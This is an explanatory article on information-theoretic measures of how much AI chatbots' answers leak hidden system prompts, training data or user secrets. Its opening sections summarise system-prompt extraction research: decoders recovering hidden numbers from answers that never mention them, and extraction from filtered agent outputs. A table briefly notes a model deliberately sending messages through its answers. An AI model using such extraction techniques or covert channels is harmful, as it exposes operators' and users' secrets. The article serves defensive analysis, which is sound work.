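# Information-theoretic security of interactive AI systems

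## An AI system as a channel that carries secrets

Information-theoretic security studies how much an attacker with unlimited computing power can learn from a system's output. The field grew out of the study of ciphers. Applied to an AI system that answers questions, it treats the system as a communication channel that takes in a secret and puts out answers, and it measures how much reading those answers reduces a person's uncertainty about the secret.

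A company can give its chatbot hidden instructions (a "system prompt") that the model reads before every conversation. Users never see these instructions, but they can type anything into the chat. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup on eight commercial models, each with a random number in its hidden instructions and an order never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then sent ordinary requests unrelated to the secret and trained small decoders to guess the number from the answers. With the best choice of request, a decoder recovered a two-digit number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

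The proposed explanation is suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a value avoids it in everything it writes, and a reader can notice the absence. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attack recovered 5% of the digits when the model had a terse confidentiality instruction and 64% when a long, emphatic policy replaced it.

### Secret, prior, channel, posterior

The secret X is a random variable representing whatever the attacker wants to learn. The prior p(x) is the probability the attacker assigns to each possible value x before seeing any output. If the secret is a random two-digit number from 00 to 99, each of the 100 values has a prior probability of 0.01.

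In a smaller example, the secret is a single bit, which is 1 if the hidden instructions tell the chatbot to favour the company's own products and 0 if they don't. The stranger starts out assigning probability one half to each value. The stranger then asks one question, and the answer leans towards 1 or 0, matching the secret bit 60% of the time.

| | Answer leans 1 | Answer leans 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
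| Secret is 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Secret is 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This table is the channel. In general, a channel lists p(y|x), the probability of each observable output y given each value x of the secret, and every row sums to 1. After seeing an output, the attacker updates the prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(x)p(y|x)/p(y). Here, an answer that leans 1 raises the stranger's probability for 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. If the stranger had started at 0.9, that answer would raise the probability to 0.93, and the opposite answer would lower it to 0.86.

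*An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) states the usual assumption that the attacker knows both the prior and the channel. This assumption is close to realistic for a public chatbot. The attacker in the two-digit experiment can write similar hidden instructions with their own numbers, query the same public model, and record how the answers vary. However, the attacker must know the secret's length, and the hidden instructions must single out the protected value.

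For the channel analogy to work well, the secret must also be fixed before the system starts, and the outputs must depend only on the secret and the system (*Formal approaches to information hiding*, 2011). A chatbot meets this condition when the question is fixed, and the model's random sampling then defines a different table for each question. A later section covers the separate problem of an attacker who chooses each question based on earlier answers.

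### Entropy, mutual information, capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit. If the attacker already assigns probability 0.9 to one of the two values, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A uniformly random two-digit number from 00 to 99 has an entropy of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

Once the output is known, the average uncertainty left over is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the entropy of the posterior averaged over the outputs. In the 60% example both posteriors are 0.6 against 0.4, whichever way the answer leans, so H(X|Y) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits. Mutual information is the difference:

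I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits

An equivalent form is I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], which compares how often the secret and output occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Mutual information is zero exactly when the output is independent of the secret, meaning that the table has the same row for every possible secret.

An answer that matches 60% of the time leaks only about 0.029 bits, because near 50% the leakage grows with the square of the attacker's edge over chance. An answer that matches 70% of the time has twice the edge and leaks 0.119 bits, about four times as much.

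Mutual information depends on the prior. For the stranger who starts at 0.9, the same answer is worth only 0.0105 bits. A defender usually does not know what attackers already believe, so it is common to quote the capacity, which is the largest mutual information over all priors:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

For the 60% channel the maximum falls at the even prior, so the capacity is 0.029 bits. No stranger, whatever they believed beforehand, gains more than that on average from one such answer. (Mutual information is one of several measures of leakage, and the next section compares it with others.)

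In the two-digit experiment, reading the answers reduced the uncertainty about the secret from 6.64 bits to 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and to 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies leaks of about 4.6 and 6.1 bits. These figures are better read as lower bounds, because Fairoze and colleagues computed the remaining uncertainty from the probabilities that the decoder assigned to each digit, and an underconfident decoder makes that uncertainty look larger than it is. This probably happened with Opus, where the decoder's best guess was always right but the calculation still gave about two bits of remaining uncertainty.

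An AI system's output can include more than the words of its answer. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) combines everything the attacker sees into one variable: the answer, any reasoning trace the service displays, and the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). It then measures the mutual information between this variable and the property the attacker wants to learn.

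### Nothing done to an output afterwards adds information

Suppose a company passes its chatbot's answers through some further step before showing them: a summariser, a translator, random noise. Call the raw answer Y and the processed one Z. If the step sees only Y, so that Z depends on the secret only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

By the data processing inequality, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The information that Y and Z together hold about X equals both I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The inequality follows because I(X;Z|Y) is zero, since Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative.

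In the running example, if a processing step flips the answer 10% of the time, the processed answer matches the secret with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the leakage falls from 0.029 bits to 0.019. For larger tables, the calculation is matrix multiplication of one channel by the next, as *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) sets out. If the step always flips the answer, the result matches the secret 40% of the time, but the leakage stays at 0.029 bits because anyone who knows about the flip can undo it.

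*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) tests whether filtering a language model's output protects its hidden instructions. The paper writes the visible answer as y = f(LLM(x|θ)), where x is the user's question, θ the hidden instructions and f whatever the service does to the raw output. When f removed the model's reasoning and tool-use records and left only the final answer, an existing attack recovered the hidden instructions less accurately. By the data-processing inequality, such a step cannot add information about θ, but it may remove very little. The paper's improved attack beat earlier ones on agents whose visible output was restricted in this way, because it extracted more of the information that remained.

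The condition that the step sees only Y is easy to break without noticing. A filter that withholds any answer matching the secret bit looks protective, but it has to know the bit to do this. An answer gets through 40% of the time, and the stranger then knows that the secret is the opposite of what the answer suggests. The other 60% of the time, the stranger sees a refusal and learns nothing. The leakage is 0.4 bits, almost fourteen times what it was with no filter. Real filters that compare an answer with the hidden instructions and block any overlap also have their own access to the secret, so the inequality does not apply to them.

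The inequality can also be used to measure leakage. Any guess based on an output is a processed version of that output, so the guess's accuracy puts a lower bound on the leakage. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. In a separate run, they showed the same model two stories written with different secret words and asked which one went with a given word. Llama 4 Maverick, whose stories were the easiest to match, scored 79%, compared with 50% for chance. Its stories therefore carried at least 0.26 bits about which was which, though the secret word never appeared in any of them.

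GPT-5.4 scored 42%, slightly worse than chance and equivalent to about 0.02 bits. When the instruction changed to avoiding every theme or image connected with the word, its score dropped to 8.8%. Reversing each guess would raise that to 91%, or 0.57 bits, so by this measure GPT-5.4 leaked roughly thirty times as much under the stronger instruction to hide. However, the stronger instruction did make the word harder to name outright. Across the seven models tested, guessers who had to do so succeeded in 45 of 210 trials before the change and 2 of 210 after.

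No model's jokes let the guesser do significantly better than chance, and Holtzman and West conclude that short-form writing does not leak. But the guesser did not know the channel, unlike the attacker in the theory, and their counts suggest that jokes may leak to a reader who does. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. For the other four it told a joke about a library, which it also told in all 15 trials with no secret. A reader who knew these counts and saw the atoms joke could be fairly sure that a secret word was present. If a secret is present half the time, the counts imply 0.53 bits of leakage about its presence. However, 15 jokes is a small sample, and the difference may come from the wording of the two prompts and have little to do with secrecy.

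### Which secrets, and who observes what

An AI system holds several kinds of secret at once, and a different person is in a position to read each of them.

| Secret | Who wants it | What they observe | Rough size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | Any user | Answers, sometimes with token probabilities or reasoning | Up to thousands of bits |
| Whether one record was in the training data | Someone who already has the record | Answers, or the probabilities the model gives to the record's text | At most 1 bit |
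| A user's prompt or private data | Whoever receives text the assistant wrote; an eavesdropper on the network | The text; packet sizes and timing | One bit to thousands |
| Dangerous knowledge | A user who lacks it | Answers, each of which may be harmless alone | Depends on what the user already knows |
| The model's weights | A paying customer; an intruder in the developer's network | Answers to chosen inputs; data leaving the network | Up to about 16 trillion bits for a trillion 16-bit parameters |

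Hidden instructions are the best-studied case, and they leak badly. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) reports recovering them fully or almost fully from 41 commercial models. The true text is not public for most of those models, so the researchers judged success by whether repeated extractions by different routes agreed. In controlled trials where they knew the text, instructing the model not to reveal it reduced extraction quality by only 6%.

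A secret about training data can be as small as one bit. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a channel whose input is one of two "adjacent" datasets, which in the usual definition differ in a single person's record. The record influences the weights, and the weights influence the answers. If the record reaches the answers by no other route, the data processing inequality implies that no set of answers can leak more about the record than the weights contain.

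The attacker seeking a user's private data is often a third party, such as the recipient of an email that an assistant drafted. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to infer facts like health conditions and financial events from an assistant's routine output. Its rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 for a judge model that looked only for the fact in the text. An eavesdropper on the network may be unable to read the text and must then use a side channel, which is something observable other than the answer's content.

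Dangerous knowledge fits the scheme less neatly, because nobody typed it in. The secret is the correct answer to a question the developer does not want answered, and the prior is what the attacker already knows. The same reply may therefore leak a lot to a novice and nothing to an expert. A related case is text that a developer has tried to make a model forget. Kaneko and Baldwin include attacks that try to recover such text.

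### Why computing power does not help the attacker

Every quantity so far depends only on the prior and the channel, not on the attacker's computing power. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a transcript, however long, can increase the information it carries about the secret. With one answer from the 60% channel and an even prior, no attacker can guess the bit correctly more than 60% of the time.

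Ordinary cryptography gives a weaker guarantee than information-theoretic security. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, which completely determines the private key, so in information-theoretic terms the public key leaks everything. The private key is protected by a hardness assumption, namely that factoring the product takes too long. Such assumptions can fail. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor such products quickly.

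The stricter standard dates from 1949, when Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* analysed ciphers against an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower". Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the case where intercepting any ciphertext leaves unchanged the probabilities the enemy assigns to the possible messages, and proved that it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

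A cipher can leak nothing to an attacker and still be useful because the intended reader has a key and the attacker does not. A chatbot's honest customers have no such key and read the same answers as an attacker, so the only way for the chatbot to leak nothing is to give answers that do not depend on the secret.

The stricter standard can also be too pessimistic, because it counts information as leaked however hard it is to extract. In *Theoretical Security*, a set of lecture notes on cryptology, Pommerening concedes that Shannon's theory has limited practical value but adds that almost no other mathematically proved guarantees of security exist. Nobody can write out the full table of answer probabilities for a large language model, so in practice analysts have to estimate the leakage from samples. A bound also covers only the outputs included in the table, so a limit computed from the text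 of the answers doesn't apply to an attacker who is timing the packets.

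## Which number should count as leakage

Two systems can have the same mutual information and still differ enormously in how easy they make it to guess the secret. Geoffrey Smith gave the standard example in 2009. The secret is a random 128-bit cryptographic key, which could be a credential that a developer pasted into an assistant's hidden instructions. System A prints the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints the number 1. System B always prints only the first 16 bits of the key.

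One key in eight is a multiple of 8, and for those keys A cuts the attacker's uncertainty from 128 bits to zero. For other keys, the attacker learns only that the key is not a multiple of 8, which helps very little. The average reduction in uncertainty is about 16 bits for A (16.17, counting that small extra) and exactly 16 bits for B. But an attacker who reads A's output can name the key about one time in eight, while an attacker who reads B's output still has 112 bits to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³.

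Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, retell Smith's own version, in which B prints 17 bits, so mutual information ranks B as the leakier system.

Mutual information comes from Shannon's theory of communication, where a sender uses a channel many times and the average matters. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, points out that an attacker may see only one output, or a few. Issa and colleagues add that a sender encodes messages so that the receiver can recover them reliably. Nobody encodes a leaked key to help the attacker, and an attacker who can test guesses doesn't need reliability, because succeeding one time in eight is enough.

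### The chance of guessing right in one try

Smith's alternative was to measure the guess directly. Before seeing any output, the attacker's best guess is the most probable value of the secret, and it is right with probability

V = max over x of p(x)

After seeing output y, the attacker picks the most probable value under the posterior. Averaged over outputs, the chance of being right is

V′ = Σ over y of max over x of p(x)p(y|x)

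Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, call these the prior and posterior vulnerability. Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V′/V), the logarithm of the factor by which the output improves the guess. (The name comes from −log₂ V, which is called the min-entropy of the secret.)

For both systems V is 2⁻¹²⁸. System A has 2¹²⁵ + 1 possible outputs, one for each multiple of 8 and one for everything else. Each contributes 2⁻¹²⁸ to the sum, so V′ is just over 1/8 and the leakage is log₂(2¹²⁵ + 1), or about 125 bits. System B has 2¹⁶ possible outputs, so V′ is 2⁻¹¹² and the leakage is 16 bits. System A now has much higher leakage than System B, which matches the greater risk to its key.

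The chatbot whose answers match a secret bit 60% of the time raises an attacker's chance of guessing the bit from 0.5 to 0.6, if both values were equally likely beforehand. The min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂ 1.2 = 0.263 bits, about nine times the mutual information of 0.029 bits. In the experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, a decoder always recovered the two-digit number, which raised the chance from 1 in 100 to 1, so the min-entropy leakage was the full 6.64 bits.

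Min-entropy leakage also has a weakness, since it can be zero even when the answer depends on the secret. The stranger who starts out 90% sure that the secret bit is 1 will still guess 1 whichever way the answer leans, and will still be right 90% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) states that the leakage is zero only when secret and output are independent, but this example shows that the claim is false.

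A ratio also doesn't show how likely the attacker was to guess the secret before the leak. After sixteen bits of leakage about B's key, the attacker still has no realistic chance of guessing it, but one bit of leakage about a one-bit secret reveals it completely. Some cryptographic definitions therefore use the difference between the probabilities of a correct guess before and after the leak. Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio because passwords and keys are already hard to guess, and the difference between two tiny probabilities is always tiny.

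### Attackers who want something other than the whole secret

An attacker may be content with part of a key, or may have a thousand tries at a password. The g-leakage framework covers such cases with a gain function g(w, x), which gives the attacker's profit from taking action w when the secret is x. The definitions keep the same shape:

V_g = max over w of Σ over x of p(x)g(w, x)

V′_g = Σ over y of max over w of Σ over x of p(x)p(y|x)g(w, x)

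and the g-leakage is log₂(V′_g/V_g). If g is 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, this is min-entropy leakage again. For an attacker with k tries, an action is a list of up to k values, and the gain is 1 if the secret is on the list. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, give further examples. One attacker wants only to know whether Alice's record is in a database, so the action is yes or no. Another wants to place a person on a map, and the gain shrinks with the distance between the guess and the truth.

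The choice of gain function can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the attacker benefits only from learning the first 16 bits of the key. B prints them every time, which raises the attacker's chance of success from 2⁻¹⁶ to 1, a leakage of 16 bits. A prints them one time in eight and otherwise leaves the attacker guessing, a leakage of about 13 bits. A is therefore somewhat better than B for a defender who fears losing only those 16 bits, although it is far worse for one who fears the theft of the whole key.

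Extra tries help the attacker little. With a million tries at the whole key, an attacker facing A still succeeds about one time in eight, because the extra tries matter only when A has printed nothing useful, and a million are then far too few to find the key. An attacker facing B succeeds with probability about 2⁻⁹². Under this gain function, A's leakage drops to about 105 bits, because a million blind tries are more likely to succeed than one. B's leakage stays at 16 bits.

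Each system leaks more than the other to some attacker, so neither is safer outright. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison called refinement, which holds when one system leaks no more than another for every prior and every gain function. It holds exactly when someone could produce the safer system's output by processing the leakier system's output, with no further access to the secret. The data processing inequality describes the same situation, so it carries over to every gain function. Under refinement, many pairs of systems, like A and B, have no order.

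### A single bound for every prior and every gain function

A defender rarely knows what an attacker believes or wants. A cautious defender therefore measures leakage in the worst case over both, which is easy to compute.

Start with one-try guessing and vary only the prior. In the formula for V′, replace each p(x) by the largest prior probability. The sum can only grow, so V′ is at most V × Σ over y of max over x of p(y|x). With a uniform prior the replacement changes nothing and the two sides are equal. The largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, the min-capacity, is therefore

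log₂ Σ over y of max over x of p(y|x)

In the table of channel probabilities, this means adding up the largest entry in each column and taking the logarithm. For the 60% channel, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which gives 0.263 bits. If the system is deterministic, every entry is 0 or 1 and the sum is the number of possible outputs, which gives 125 bits for A and 16 for B. An output with only two possible values can therefore leak at most one bit by this measure, whatever system produces it.

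We can also sum the column maxima for the filter from the previous section, which withholds any answer that matches the secret bit. Its three possible outputs are the two misleading answers, each with a column maximum of 0.4, and a refusal, which has probability 0.6 whatever the secret. The maxima sum to 1.4, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.4 ≈ 0.485 bits, nearly twice that of the unfiltered chatbot.

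Next, let the gain function vary too. In V′_g, replace p(y|x) by the largest entry in column y and move it outside the inner sum. What remains inside is V_g, so

V′_g ≤ V_g × Σ over y of max over x of p(y|x)

Dividing by V_g shows that no gain function, under any prior, yields more leakage than the min-capacity. Mestel calls this the "miracle" theorem and credits it to Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith. The result is surprising because min-capacity is defined for an attacker who gets one guess and no credit for a near miss, yet it also bounds the leakage to an attacker who gets a thousand guesses or wants only part of the secret.

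The proof replaces p(y|x) with something larger, which is valid only if gains are never negative. For example, an attacker might earn 1 for guessing the secret bit and lose 0.9 for a wrong guess, perhaps because the service then closes the account. Guessing blind earns 0.05 on average. After one answer from the 60% channel, guessing earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.24. This is 4.8 times as much, an increase of 2.26 bits, far above the supposed limit of 0.263 bits. Gonze and colleagues state the theorem for gain functions with any real values, which is too broad. Mestel restricts gains to between 0 and 1, as do Kawamoto and colleagues, and the theorem holds under that restriction.

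### Why this bound is also the maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues reached the same formula from a different starting point. They suppose that the attacker wants some quantity U that depends on X, possibly with added randomness, and that the defender doesn't know what U is. For example, a person typing a password over a network reveals the keystroke timing X, and the attacker wants the password U. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor, over every possible U, by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing U.

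It cannot exceed the min-capacity, because guessing U is a case of the gain-function setup, with g(u, x) equal to the probability of u given x. Issa and colleagues show that it reaches the min-capacity by constructing a U that "shatters" each value of the secret into pieces of equal probability. For the stranger who was 90% sure, suppose the hidden instructions have ten equally likely wordings, nine of which favour the company's products, so that the bit is 1 with probability 0.9. The stranger wants the exact wording, and a blind guess is right 10% of the time. After an answer leaning towards 1, the stranger names one of the nine favouring wordings, and after an answer leaning towards 0, the neutral one. These guesses are right 12% of the time. The answer therefore improves the chance of success by a factor of 1.2, the same as for an even prior, although it doesn't help the stranger guess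 the bit itself.

Maximal leakage depends only on which values of the secret are possible, not on how likely they are. Issa and colleagues show that it stays the same even if the attacker chooses what to guess after seeing the output, needs only an approximate answer, or has several tries.

Maximal leakage never falls below mutual information, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. For an answer that matches the secret bit 51% of the time, maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times the mutual information of 0.0003 bits. Maximal leakage also never falls below capacity, which the previous section gave as the largest mutual information over all priors, and that gap can be arbitrarily large too. Capacity is the maximum rate at which someone could send messages reliably through the channel. Issa and colleagues therefore recommend it for covert channels, where sender and receiver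 cooperate, and not for leaks.

The bound also applies to secrets that the system never handles. In *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016) describe a user whose password is A, B or C and who has to change it to a different one of these letters. When the user logs in with the new password, an onlooker glimpses a letter that the user did not type, which raises the chance of guessing the new password from 1/3 to 1/2. But the user still has the old password on another account, which played no part in the login. The glimpsed letter is the old password with probability 1/2, so the chance of guessing the old password also rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In both cases the leakage is log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits, which is the min-capacity of the glimpse.

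A limit on leakage about an AI system's hidden instructions also limits leakage about anything a reader could infer from them, such as an unannounced product, as long as the answers depend on the product only through the instructions. If the product also appeared in the model's training data, the limit no longer covers it.

Maximal leakage also limits the increase in the chance of guessing any quantity, measured as a difference rather than a ratio. Issa and colleagues show that if maximal leakage is L bits, the increase is at most 1 − 2⁻ᴸ. For the 60% channel, this limit is 17 percentage points.

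### Rare answers that give everything away

All the measures so far average over outputs. Saeidian and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two channels for a secret that has three equally likely values. In the first channel, value 1 always produces output 1, value 2 produces output 1 or 2 with equal chance, and value 3 produces output 2 or 3 with equal chance. In the second, each value produces its own output two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. The highest probability of each output under any value, summed over the three outputs, is 2 in both channels, so both have a maximal leakage of 1 bit. But output 3 of the first channel occurs only when the secret is value 3, whereas every output of the second channel is possible under all three values.

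Pointwise maximal leakage scores each output separately:

ℓ(y) = log₂ max over x of p(x|y)/p(x)

This is the largest factor by which seeing y raises the probability of any value of the secret. Saeidian and colleagues prove that it is also the largest factor by which seeing y can raise the expected gain of any attacker whose gains are non-negative.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
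| First channel | 1 bit (seen 1/2 of the time) | 0.58 bits (1/3) | 1.58 bits (1/6) |
| Second channel | 1 bit (1/3) | 1 bit (1/3) | 1 bit (1/3) |

In both rows, the factors behind these figures (2, 1.5 and 3 for the first channel) average 2 when weighted by how often each output occurs. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of that average.

*Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that averaging can severely understate the risk from rare, revealing outputs. Suppose a chatbot holds one private bit about each of its users, reveals it in one conversation in a thousand, and otherwise reveals nothing. The maximal leakage is log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a day, about a thousand of them reveal the bit completely. Issa and colleagues defend the average where the designer can accept a small chance of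 disaster, but concede that it is the wrong choice for an individual's medical data.

A defender might compromise by promising that leakage stays below some level most of the time. Saeidian and colleagues showed that harmless processing can break such a promise. In their example the secret has four equally likely values. Two rare outputs, each with probability 1/12, leak 2 bits, and the common output leaks 0.263. The promise "at most 0.263 bits, at least five times in six" therefore holds. Now suppose someone relabels one rare output "heads" and the other "tails", and tosses a fair coin to relabel the common output. Every output then leaks 0.415 bits, so the promise fails every time. The processing lowers the total (maximal leakage) from 0.74 bits to 0.415, but it spreads the rare leaks over all the outputs. Saeidian and colleagues propose a different guarantee that still holds after processing.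 It limits the leakage of every group of outputs whose combined probability is above a given level, so that rare outputs count together.

### The epsilon of local differential privacy

Pointwise maximal leakage still assumes a particular prior. Taking the worst case over priors as well as outputs leads to local differential privacy, a standard that companies including Google, Apple and Microsoft have used to collect statistics from users' devices. Each device randomises its data before sending it. The mechanism satisfies the standard with parameter ε if, for every output y and every pair of values x and x′,

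p(y|x) ≤ e^ε × p(y|x′)

For the 60% channel the largest ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so ε is ln 1.5, or 0.585 in bits. Issa and colleagues prove that this equals the largest pointwise leakage over all priors. The worst prior makes the better-supported value very unlikely. For example, a stranger who gives the bit a 1% chance of being 1 raises that to 1.49% after seeing an answer that leans towards 1. The factor of increase approaches 1.5 as the starting probability shrinks. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) accordingly treats pointwise maximal leakage as a generalisation of local differential privacy.

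Gonze and colleagues put the average-case and worst-case measures into one framework. The average-case capacity is the sum of column maxima, and the worst-case capacity is e^ε. The worst-case capacity is never smaller than the average-case one, so a small ε guarantees a small maximal leakage. But the two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. The chatbot that reveals its bit once in a thousand conversations has an infinite ε, because the revealing answer would be impossible if the bit had the other value. It is therefore worse than the 60% channel by ε, even though its maximal leakage is almost two hundred times smaller.

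Two systems with the same ε can also leak different amounts. In randomised response, a device reports its true value with some probability and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. Optimised unary encoding, which Gonze and colleagues also analyse, turns the value into a row of bits with a single 1 and randomises each bit separately. For a secret with two possible values and ε = ln 2, no output of either method is more than twice as likely under one value as under the other. By Gonze and colleagues' formulas, the column maxima add up to 1.33 for randomised response and 1.17 for unary encoding, so an attacker with an even prior guesses the secret correctly 67% and 58% of the time, respectively. A bound from Saeidian and colleagues implies that randomised response leaks the most that its ε allows, so ε describes its average leakage about as well as it can but overstates that of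 other methods.

The number of possible secrets also matters. With ε still at ln 2, randomised response on a two-digit number raises an attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 1% to 1.98%. That is almost the full doubling that ε permits, but the attacker is still wrong 98% of the time.

The main complaint against ε is that it becomes infinite whenever one secret rules out an output that another allows, however little that output reveals. Saeidian and colleagues describe a channel with n equally likely secrets and n outputs. Every output is equally likely under every secret, except that one secret never produces the first output. With n = 100, no output leaks more than 0.0145 bits, yet ε is infinite, just as it would be if the system printed the secret. This matters for language models because many services discard improbable tokens before sampling, which can make an answer possible under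 one set of hidden instructions and impossible under another.

The infinity does correspond to an attacker who is almost sure that the secret is the one exceptional value. This attacker learns from the first output that the belief was wrong. If the only remaining alternative had a one-in-a-million chance beforehand, its probability has risen a millionfold. The attacker sees that output very rarely. A defender has to decide whether to plan for such an attacker, and the priors under which ε is large are often ones that no real attacker holds.

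The table below sets the measures side by side, with their values for one answer from the 60% channel where the prior is even.

| Measure | 60% channel | What it tells the defender of an AI system | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information | 0.029 bits | How much uncertainty about the secret an answer removes on average | Occasional answers that reveal everything, as in system A |
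| Capacity | 0.029 bits | How fast a model could deliberately send messages out through its answers | Guesses that are right only some of the time |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.263 bits | How much likelier an attacker is to guess a hidden key in one try | Partial secrets; shifts in belief that leave the best guess unchanged |
| g-leakage | Depends on the gain function | How much a specified attacker profits, for example one with ten tries | Attackers with other aims |
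| Min-capacity, or maximal leakage | 0.263 bits | The most that any attacker can gain on average, whatever they believe or want | The worst single answer; attackers who pay for wrong guesses |
| Pointwise maximal leakage | 0.263 bits for either answer | How much one particular answer gave away | Attackers with a different prior |
| ε of local differential privacy | 0.585 bits | The most that any answer can give away under any prior | How often that happens; differences between systems with the same ε |

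## How leakage adds up when the attacker chooses the questions

An attacker can ask a chatbot many questions, and the leakage of the whole conversation follows from the chain rule for mutual information. If the answers are Y₁ to Y_T, then

I(X; Y₁, …, Y_T) = Σ over t of I(X; Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1})

Each term is a conditional mutual information, the average amount by which answer t reduces the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the earlier answers. The rule holds exactly, because the uncertainty left after one answer is the starting point for the next. It also covers an adaptive attacker, who chooses each question based on earlier answers, as long as the attacker has no other source of information about the secret. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) state this condition formally in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*. A question based only on the conversation so far reveals nothing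 new about the secret, so only the answers add to the leakage.

Suppose a chatbot samples each answer afresh, and each answer matches a secret bit 60% of the time. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a stranger asks the same question twice, the first answer leaks 0.0290 bits. The second leaks another 0.0279, slightly less because it partly repeats what the first revealed. When the attacker fixes all the questions in advance and the answers share no randomness, the total leakage never exceeds the sum of the separate leakages. Without those two conditions, the total can be far higher than the sum.

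### Answers that reveal nothing on their own

Suppose a chatbot tosses a coin at the start of a session and stores the result R. One question makes it print R. Another makes it print X XOR R, which is 0 if the secret bit X equals R and 1 if it doesn't.

R is a coin toss, so it carries no information about X. X XOR R is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever X is. Each answer alone leaks zero bits, but anyone who has both can XOR them to recover X. In the chain rule, the first term, I(X;Y₁), is 0 and the second, I(X;Y₂|Y₁), is 1, because X XOR R determines X once R is known. A defender who adds up the separate leakages gets 0 instead of 1 because they use I(X;Y₂) in place of I(X;Y₂|Y₁).

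A more cautious measure doesn't fix this. Neither answer alone is informative under any prior belief about X, so each has zero capacity and zero maximal leakage. But for the pair, each of the four possible outcomes has a highest probability of 1/2 across the values of X. These add up to 2, so the maximal leakage of the pair is 1 bit. The defender has to either treat R as part of the secret or work out what the second answer leaks after each possible first answer. This matters in practice because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, so a random choice in one reply can affect all the later ones.

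### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Choosing questions adaptively can increase leakage even when the answers share no randomness. Let the secret consist of a random bit A and a random 4-bit string B, 5 bits in all. The attacker can ask for A directly. In a second type of question, the attacker names a value a and receives B if A equals a, or 4 fresh random bits otherwise.

Asking for A leaks 1 bit, and naming a value leaks 2 bits under the prior. When a value is named, the output is always 4 uniformly random bits, so its entropy is 4 bits. Given the secret, the output is predictable half the time and uniformly random the other half, so 2 bits of entropy remain on average. No single question therefore leaks more than 2 bits, and a defender might expect two questions to leak at most 4.

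| Two questions | Total leakage |
| --- | --- |
| Ask for A, and name 0 whatever the answer | 3 bits |
| Name 0, then name 1 | 4 bits |
| Ask for A, then name the value it returned | 5 bits |

The adaptive attacker learns everything. Once A is known, the question about B leaks 4 bits instead of 2.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose A is a 10-bit access code and B is a 1,000-bit document that the system reveals to anyone who names the code. Naming a random code has a 1 in 1,024 chance of revealing the document, so it leaks just under 1 bit on average. Asking for the code leaks 10 bits. Measured before the attacker has learned anything, the two leaks add up to about 11 bits, but an attacker who asks for the code and then uses it learns all 1,010.

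A safe bound on what one question leaks is its capacity, the largest leakage under any belief the attacker might reach. After a given history, the next answer leaks what the question would leak under the attacker's belief at that point. Each term in the chain rule is a conditional mutual information, which is the average of these amounts over all histories. If no belief allows more than C bits, no term exceeds C, so T questions leak at most T × C bits. In the small example, the question about B reaches its capacity of 4 bits when the attacker is certain of A. The bound for two questions is therefore 8 bits, which is loose because the secret contains only 5.

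Maximal leakage avoids this error because it doesn't depend on how likely the values of the secret are. The question about B has 16 possible outputs, each of which is certain for some value of the secret, so its maximal leakage is log₂ 16 = 4 bits from the start. Adding 1 bit for A gives a total of 5 bits.

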